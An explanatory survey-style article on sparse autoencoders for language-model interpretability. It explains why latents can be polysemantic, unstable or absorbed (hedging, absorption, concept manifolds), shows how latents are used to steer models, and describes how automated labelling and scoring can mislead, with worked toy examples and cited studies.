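# Polysemantic and unstable sparse autoencoder features: limits on reading and editing language models

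## What sparse autoencoder latents are and how they are used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few parts, called latents, drawn from a very large pool. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, and they label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. People can read a labelled latent to see whether a concept is present in the model's processing, or change the latent to alter what the model writes. Both uses depend on the latent matching its label, which it can fail to do in several ways.

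### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes the update as $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$, where $h_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ is that layer's computation. Editing relies on this addition, because a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer stays in the sum at later layers unless one of them cancels it.

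Reading such a vector one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one does, is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

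The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. Suppose that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others seem slightly present too. If most concepts are absent most of the time, there is little interference.

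Elhage and colleagues showed the tradeoff by training a network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, most feature directions cannot line up with single neurons, and each neuron responds to many features.

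Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This result helped persuade the group to stop trying to build language models with monosemantic neurons and instead train a separate network to decompose the activations of a finished model.

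### Encoding and decoding

That separate network is the SAE. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in essentially this form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per latent, adds a bias vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ with one entry per latent, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most results to zero. The output $z$ has $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Entry $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, and the latent is active when $z_j$ is above zero. The decoder builds $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is latent $j$'s decoder direction $d_j$, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents'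 directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed bias $b_{\text{dec}}$.

A latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the SAE's output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same vector for both, but most later SAEs let them differ. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. They look for the concept in the decoder direction because a detector's weights also depend on what it must distinguish the concept from.

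In its basic form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets its weight. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high $\lambda$ turns more latents off but loses information, while a low one reconstructs better with codes that are harder to interpret. The loss has no term for meaning. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and whether those parts match concepts is something researchers have to find out afterwards.

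In an invented example, a model's activations have only two entries, and an SAE has three latents labelled baking, law and sailing. Their decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, and here the sailing direction overlaps with the other two. The encoder rows are the same three vectors, and the decoder bias is zero. On the last word of "The court fined the bakery", the activation is $x = (2, 1)$, which represents two units of baking, one of law and no sailing. Multiplying $x$ by the encoder rows gives 2 for baking, 1 for law and 0.4 for sailing. The 0.4 is interference caused by the overlap between directions.

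The effect of that 0.4 depends on $\sigma$. The oldest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the rest, so with no encoder bias the sailing latent would be active at 0.4. A bias of −0.5 on every latent removes this false activation and gives $z = (1.5, 0.5, 0)$, but now baking and law are too weak and the reconstruction is $(1.5, 0.5)$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this dilemma to argue against ReLU. The L1 penalty makes the problem worse because it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, and so shrinks all of them.

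Newer activation rules separate whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, sets the others to zero and needs no sparsity penalty. With $k = 2$ and no encoder bias, the example gives $z = (2, 1, 0)$ and an exact reconstruction. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the largest $n \times k$ values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active latents instead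 of their size. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would also give $(2, 1, 0)$.

SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly in practice. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. Its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$, evidently contains a good deal of information that the model uses but no latent describes.

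### Latents, features and words

Many papers call the units of an SAE "features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) usefully distinguishes features from latents. A feature is a concept or variable that the language model itself represents. A latent is a unit that the SAE learned, and it may capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or none.

Nobody has a list of the true features to compare latents with, and there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, but only tentatively. In practice, most people use something like the test in *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery: a unit is interpretable if its values track the presence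 or absence of a single concept.

A polysemantic latent is also different from a word with several meanings. A latent that fires on every "bar", whether it means a pub or a piece of metal, may be monosemantic, with the word itself as its concept. The neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests is polysemantic although no ambiguous word connects them. A word or symbol can also have more than one latent. Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". Ambiguous words do make testing harder. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that in "The bar closes at 4" the activation at "bar" cannot depend on the words after it, because these models pass information only forward through the text. If latents for both senses are weakly active at that position, the cause may be the model's uncertainty rather than a defect in the SAE.

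### Reading and editing

To read a latent, a researcher runs a text through the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes the activation at each token and looks at $z_j$. This does not change the model's behaviour. Edits come in three forms.

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation, and the model continues from there:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses this form in its study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, and the addition is the same whether or not the latent was already active.

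Clamping fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen take over from Templeton and colleagues, the experimenter encodes $x$, sets the error term $e$ aside, replaces $z_j$ with $\alpha$, decodes, and adds $e$ back. Everything except latent $j$'s contribution cancels, which leaves

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j$$

Clamping is therefore steering with a strength that varies by token. The strength is large where the latent was inactive and zero where its activation already equaled $\alpha$. Papers choose $\alpha$ differently. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, expresses it as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation, while *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps hazard latents to their average activation on cases the model had correctly flagged, or to twice that average.

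Ablating a latent means clamping it to zero, which subtracts its contribution, $z_j d_j$. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, as one would expect.

In the invented example, with ReLU and the bias of −0.5, suppose someone clamps sailing to 2. It was at zero, so the activation moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, -0.8) = (3.2, -0.6)$. Encoding the new activation gives 2.7 for baking, 0 for law and 1.9 for sailing. The edit turned sailing on as intended, but it also raised baking from 1.5 and turned law off. The overlaps are this large because three directions share a plane. In a real model the directions overlap much less, but there are thousands or millions of them.

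Ablating law instead gives $(2, 1) - 0.5 \times (0, 1) = (2, 0.5)$. Half of the law component remains because the SAE captured only half of it. The other half was in the error term, which was added back.

### Four faults

A latent can respond to more than one kind of thing. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the first five latents of one SAE, and it described one as responding to the number 5 and, at lower activations, to personal names and some nouns. Knowing only that this latent is active, a reader can't tell which of these is present.

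A latent can also be active on one text and inactive on another that contains the same concept. Bolik and colleagues compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" and found that adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though the phrase still described the same kind of object. The activation rule can cause some of this, because TopK fixes the number of active latents, so each latent that becomes active displaces another.

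A latent can fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained on the same data with the same settings but from different random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small older model. They found that many latents had a close match in nearly every run, while a smaller group had a close match in almost none.

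Finally, editing a latent can have inconsistent effects, and a stronger edit does not always have a stronger effect. *AxBench* reports that clamping latents to small values had much the same effect as clamping them to large ones, a trend it calls odd. Both brought the target concept into the text and made the model worse at following instructions.

A latent can have one of these faults without the others. One of Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latents fires only on apostrophes, so its meaning is clear, but it doesn't fire on many of them. That counts as inconsistent firing if the latent is labeled "apostrophes", but it may not if a narrower label names the context. A general latent can also fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role, which researchers call feature absorption. The latents that failed to reappear in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs were often easy to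 describe, and many responded to a particular word fragment, to capital letters or to punctuation. Conversely, two concepts that nearly always occur together in the training text could share one latent in every run, making that latent mixed but reproducible.

Accurate reading also doesn't guarantee successful editing. *Interpretability without actionability* reports that mechanistic methods, including clamping, could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. This can happen with a latent because its encoder row may pick out the right texts while its decoder direction writes something broader, or something that later layers use little.

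## Why one latent can stand for several concepts

Latents that mix features can sometimes reconstruct activations more accurately, or with fewer active latents, than latents that each match one feature. The SAE's objective causes this mixing, so changing the objective or the SAE's size could change it. Other mixing starts in the language model, which stores some concepts across several dimensions and others in overlapping directions. Retraining the SAE can't restore a distinction that the activations don't contain.

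### Too few latents

When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, a latent for one feature tends to pick up part of another feature correlated with it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025).

The smallest case has one latent and two features, A and B, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose that A is present at strength 1 on half of all inputs. B is present, also at strength 1, on a fifth of the inputs that contain A, and never without A. The activation $x$ is then $(1,0)$ on 40% of inputs, $(1,1)$ on 10%, and zero on the rest. Suppose also that the latent encodes and decodes with the same vector $d = (a, b)$ of length 1, and that there are no biases. Its activation is $d \cdot x$, its reconstruction is $(d \cdot x)\,d$, and the squared error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the error is

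$$0.4\,(1 - a^2) + 0.1\,\bigl(2 - (a+b)^2\bigr).$$

A latent that matches A exactly has $d = (1,0)$. It makes no error when A is alone and an error of 1 when B is there too, which averages to 0.1. But the smallest average error is 0.076, at about $d = (0.97, 0.23)$. This mixed latent raises the error from 0 to 0.05 on the many inputs with A alone, but cuts it from 1 to 0.55 on inputs with both. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't prevent this mixing, because B never occurs without A, so the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one. The label "A" therefore correctly describes when the mixed latent fires, but steering with it also adds some B.

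Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on data of this kind. When B was present on a fifth of the inputs that contained A, B's share of the latent was about a quarter of A's, close to the calculated ratio. When the two features were independent, the latent learned A alone. When B was more common alongside A, without depending on it, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one, because including B now made the latent fire more often. When B was less common alongside A, the latent took on a negative amount of B, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. In both correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features.

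The true features of a language model are unknown, so the group measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained it and an unextended copy further on the same text. If an old latent had been representing part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. On Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, these shifts were much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones. They were still larger than chance at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE tested.

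In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Hedging predicts this change, but the measure would also pick up any other change that adding a latent causes in the old ones.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. A second SAE started at this correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from the solution,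 and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature. When the correlations were reversed, those latents took on a negative amount of the first feature instead.

SAEs mix concepts in one latent for much the same reason that they hedge. When an SAE has to leave out a latent, its error is smaller if the remaining latents already contain part of what is missing. In a larger toy model, with 50 features of which 11 are present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs, each with five active latents. The trained SAE had mixed latents and a squared error of 2.73, while the one they built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would wrongly select the one with mixed latents.

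Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent. The damage from too few was hard to undo. An SAE that started training with 20 active latents and was reduced to 11 learned the right features, while one that started with 2 and was increased to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Negative components may cause more trouble in practice than positive ones, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative component for Harry Potter. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. For real models, this conclusion relies on a proxy, because the correct number of active latents is unknown.

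### When one feature implies another

Some features form a hierarchy. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both "short" and "starts with S" will have the first feature only where it also has the second. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a sparsity penalty then favors SAEs that turn off the general latent when the specific one is active.

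Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "snake" the activation is $f_1$, and on "short" it is $f_1 + f_2$. Here are two SAEs that both rebuild these activations exactly:

| | Clean SAE | Absorbing SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General latent: encoder row | $f_1$ | $f_1 - f_2$ |
| General latent: decoder direction | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
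| Specific latent: encoder row | $f_2$ | $f_2$ |
| Specific latent: decoder direction | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Activations on "snake" (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on "short" (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

On "short", the absorbing SAE uses one latent instead of two, and its activations add up to 1 instead of 2. (If every decoder direction must have length 1, the sum is 1.41, still less than 2.) Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours the absorbing SAE. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

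There is also a smooth path from one SAE to the other. Set the general latent's encoder row to $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the specific latent's decoder direction to $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the average sum of activations is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general only}},$$

where the two $p$'s are the probabilities of the two kinds of input. Each increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty, so gradient descent can slide from no absorption to full absorption without ever making the reconstruction worse.

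Absorption harms the two latents differently. The general latent writes only "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "short". The specific latent fires only on "short", so its label looks right, but the latent writes both "short" and "starts with S". The texts that activate it wouldn't reveal the second meaning.

In a toy model with four features and four latents, Chanin and colleagues found that the latents recovered the features perfectly when the features were independent. When they made a specific feature depend on a general one, the latents for those two features showed absorption and the other two did not. When they also varied the strength of the general feature, absorption became partial, and a modest change in that strength could decide whether the general latent was active at all. With the specific feature present at strength 1, the general latent's activation was 0.22 when the general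 feature had strength 1, 0.12 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75.

The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a second latent, for variants of that word, fires instead. To test whether the second latent carried the spelling information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words starting with S from others. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent is on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction.

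Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent. This is good evidence that the model used the "starts with S" part of the latent, even though "short" is the obvious label for it.

Chanin and colleagues then tested hundreds of SAEs for such cases and found absorption in every one. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general latent doesn't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. They also tested only first-letter identification, which has unusually clear right answers, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as deception or bias.

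Feature splitting is related to absorption but milder. A small SAE may have one latent for a general concept, such as mathematics, where a larger one has several for its parts, such as algebra and geometry. In another Gemma SAE, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover the concept of starting with that letter. Someone who finds only one will miss half the concept, but the missing half has a clear description, whereas the exceptions under absorption look arbitrary.

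### Concepts that fill several dimensions

So far, each feature has been a single direction, but some concepts don't fit this description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents concepts whose values vary gradually. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle, years on a helix, and colours on a curved surface. The researchers call these shapes manifolds but leave open whether they meet the strict mathematical definition. The model seems to use these shapes, because when the researchers moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of the words the model might write also changed smoothly.

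A circle has no natural axes, so many different sets of SAE latents can reconstruct it equally well. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, about 51 degrees apart, and an SAE has four latents pointing in directions 90 degrees apart. With ReLU, each latent is active on the half of the circle it faces, and together they reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. If one latent points at Monday, it fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If all four are rotated by about 26 degrees, half the gap between days, the reconstruction is still exact, but that latent now points between Monday and Tuesday and fires on four days, Sunday to Wednesday. The reconstruction is exact at every other angle too, and for points spread evenly around the whole circle, the L1 penalty is also the same at every angle.

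A latent of this kind responds to several days, and its boundaries depend on chance during training. Nothing in the model favours one set of boundaries over another, so a better optimiser wouldn't make them less arbitrary. With seven latents, the SAE could instead give each day its own latent. That would be sparser, but a point between two days, such as late Monday evening, would still need a mixture of latents, and nothing in the latents would show that Monday is next to Tuesday.

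Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs every point on it. In *shattering*, different patches of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. On synthetic data, TopK SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the researchers raised the number of active latents, $k$, and capture was best near $k = 4$.

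Five types of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, mostly showed dilution. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as more latents were included, well past the manifold's number of dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that fired on years in the same decade. Neither kind identifies a single year, so a reader has to combine them to tell which year it is.

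The researchers also compared latents across different SAEs. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on a single manifold agreed strongly, which suggests that the SAEs had divided up the same shape in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this freedom in how to divide a shape could explain why retrained SAEs differ. It can't be the whole explanation, because many of the latents that failed to reappear in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs responded to word fragments or punctuation, which are not obviously points on a continuous scale.

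### When recovery is possible

Suppose, then, that every feature really is a single direction. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE could recover such features. They write the activation as $x = Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $f$ lists the strengths of the features. Their main assumptions are:

- There are more features than dimensions.
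- The strengths are independent, never negative, and each zero with probability $S$.
- Any two feature directions are at a right angle or wider, so they can interfere with each other only negatively.
- The SAE encodes and decodes with the same weights, has no biases, and minimises reconstruction error alone.

If the SAE has at least as many latents as features, and $S$ is close to 1, the true feature directions give the best possible reconstruction. The latents are then $z = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f)$. When only one feature is present, $W^{\top} W f$ has that feature's strength in its own entry and zero or negative numbers in the others, so ReLU gives $z = f$.

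When several features are present together, they subtract from one another, even though every latent has the right direction. In one of the paper's examples, the first feature has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. Their strengths are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, so the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the latent values are $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The second feature is the strongest but appears weaker than the first, which Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking. The third disappears, which they call feature vanishing. Strengths of $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ would have produced the same activation, so neither an SAE nor any other method could tell the two cases apart from this activation alone.

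In another example, the SAE causes part of the loss. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, but the latents are $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Equal amounts of the three features cancel out, so the model has already lost 0.3 of each. The remaining $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ would rebuild the activation exactly and show the second feature. The encoder doesn't find this solution because it computes every latent in a single step, without checking how the latents combine.

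The theory assumes that no two feature directions are less than a right angle apart, which limits it to at most $2n$ features in $n$ dimensions. Superposition is supposed to let models store far more. The synthetic experiments exceeded the $2n$ limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, and the average number of features that activated a latent still fell as the features became sparser. The trend therefore seems to hold outside the theorem.

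Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when there are exactly as many latents as features, but this fails without a sparsity penalty. For example, if two pairs of opposite features lie along the axes of a plane, four latents along the axes recover them. The same four latents rotated to any other angle also reconstruct every activation exactly, as in the days-of-the-week example. A sparsity penalty would favor the latents along the axes, because a feature on its own needs only one latent if that latent is aligned with it, but two if they are not. The penalty can't favor one angle for points spread evenly around a circle, because no angle fits them better than any other.

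Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error with latents that match none of the true features. They also show that training can get stuck on a mixed latent when a better solution exists. Suppose two features at right angles never occur together, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent fires on both features and writes a direction halfway between them, while the second never fires. No small change to the weights reduces the error, although giving each latent its own feature would remove it. Restarting latents that never fire can help, and the group got a lower final error when they did this while training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

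Tang and colleagues tested SAEs under close to ideal conditions, on a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was absent 99% of the time, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder row had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. By this standard, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs recovered about 85% of the features, and ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. The test may undercount the features that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs learned, because an encoder row can differ from a feature's direction even when the decoder direction matches it.

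As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose training the SAE with less weight on reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features. The true amount of mixing is unknown, so they use variance as a stand-in and treat high-variance dimensions as less mixed. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, reweighting raised the auto-interpretability score in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and 3.8 on average. This score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written label. It doesn't measure whether the latents moved closer to the model's true features, and reweighting can't recover feature strengths that cancelled out before reaching the SAE.

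### What a wider SAE changes

Making the SAE wider reduces hedging and increases absorption. The pair of features in the one-latent example can produce both. With one latent, the SAE hedges by mixing some of B into the latent for A. A second latent removes the reconstruction error, but the two latents still don't separate A and B cleanly. Because B never occurs without A, the sparsity penalty is lower if the latent for A stays off when B is present and the latent for B also reconstructs A.

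Measurements on language models show the same pattern. Chanin and colleagues measured less hedging in wider SAEs, but *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000. A wider SAE has more latents for specific things, such as single words, and each can take over part of a general latent's role. Making the SAE narrower to avoid absorption increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, have a similar trade-off within a single SAE.

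Making an SAE wider doesn't fix a limit on active latents that is set too low. In the toy model with five features, the SAE that drifted away from the correct solution already had enough latents for all five. Extra width also doesn't determine how to divide up a circle. It lets the SAE cut the circle into smaller pieces, but doesn't make any set of cuts the right one. Cui and colleagues also say that the benefits of width level off because features interfere with one another. Their examples do show interference, but their experiments vary feature sparsity, not SAE width, so they don't show where the levelling off would begin.

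## Checking what a latent stands for

A latent can mix concepts because of how the SAE was built or how the model stores them, so researchers have to test each label against the latent's activations. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to inspect, so language models usually do the labelling and the testing.

### Labelling and scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs for two open models on 10 million tokens from a public training corpus and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short label. A language model judge then used the label to predict which other passages activate the latent. They estimated the cost of labelling a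 million latents at about $200.

The judge's task varies. In simulation, the oldest version, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on activating tokens. Suppose a latent fires on "the" in legal contracts, but its label is just "the word 'the'". The label would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

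The corpus used to check a latent may not contain the latent's concept. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents per layer, about 30% of latents fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%. Showing only short passages also hides any dependence on text before the passage.

The choice of passages affects the label too. Labels based only on the strongest activations were often concise and accurate for those passages, but didn't describe passages that activated the latent more weakly. When Paulo and colleagues sampled from each tenth of the activation range instead, some labels became too broad to mean anything. Some latents have no simple label based on input text. One made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no obvious common theme, and its label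 scored only 0.6 on detection. A label that predicts when a latent fires also may not predict what steering with it does.

### Weak activations and rare triggers

A latent's meaning can be less clear at low activations. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent from a two-layer language model that fires on a token if "board" followed the same token earlier in the text. For example, it fires on "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier. The researchers wrote a simple rule to find this pattern and compared it with the latent's activations. Strong activations almost always matched the rule, but many weak ones did not.

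They give several possible reasons. The rule may have missed looser versions of the pattern. The SAE had about 16,000 latents for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so features without their own latent could appear as mixtures of others. Interference between overlapping directions would also cause weak activations. None of these would give the latent a second meaning, but a reader who sees only the strongest activations can't tell whether it has one. Someone using the latent as a detector could ignore activations below a threshold, but would then have to state the threshold along with the label.

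A second meaning can also escape notice because it is rare. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose a researcher labels it "Socrates" and tests the label on 100 random passages of 32 tokens each. If the mentions are scattered independently, there is a 73% chance that the latent fires in none of the passages. The judge then correctly predicts no activation every time, and the label gets a perfect score, as could a label unrelated to either trigger.

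The usual remedy is to choose test passages so that half of them activate the latent. This exposes a completely wrong label, but not necessarily one that is partly right. If Los Angeles causes one in 50 of the latent's activations, a test with 50 activating passages and 50 others will contain about one mention of it, and the label "Socrates" will score about 99%. The labelling model may not have been shown any passages about Los Angeles, since a random sample of 40 activating passages has a 45% chance of being entirely about Socrates. Leaving Los Angeles out of the label may not matter on text like the test corpus, but in a collection of travel articles, nearly every activation could be about Los Angeles.

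### The latents that contribute most

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its average score over a random sample of latents, which counts every latent equally. Some latents contribute much more to the SAE's output than others, though. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_j(x) = \frac{z_j(x)}{\sum_i z_i(x)},$$

and average this over tokens to rank the latents. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, a plain average gives those ten a combined weight of less than 0.1%.

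Their scoring method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), samples 20 latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking, leaving out latents that fire too rarely to test. A language model labels each latent from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. A judge then uses only the label to rank three other passages by activation, one high, one medium and one low. The score is the share of questions where the judge gets the whole order right, and guessing would average one in six. Because every question spans a range of activations, a judge can't score well by always predicting that the latent is inactive.

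Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small, and only 65% of individual SAEs showed it. It was larger in some types, such as BatchTopK SAEs, where scores rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs showed no significant difference. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because the training settings for those SAEs left many latents active at once.

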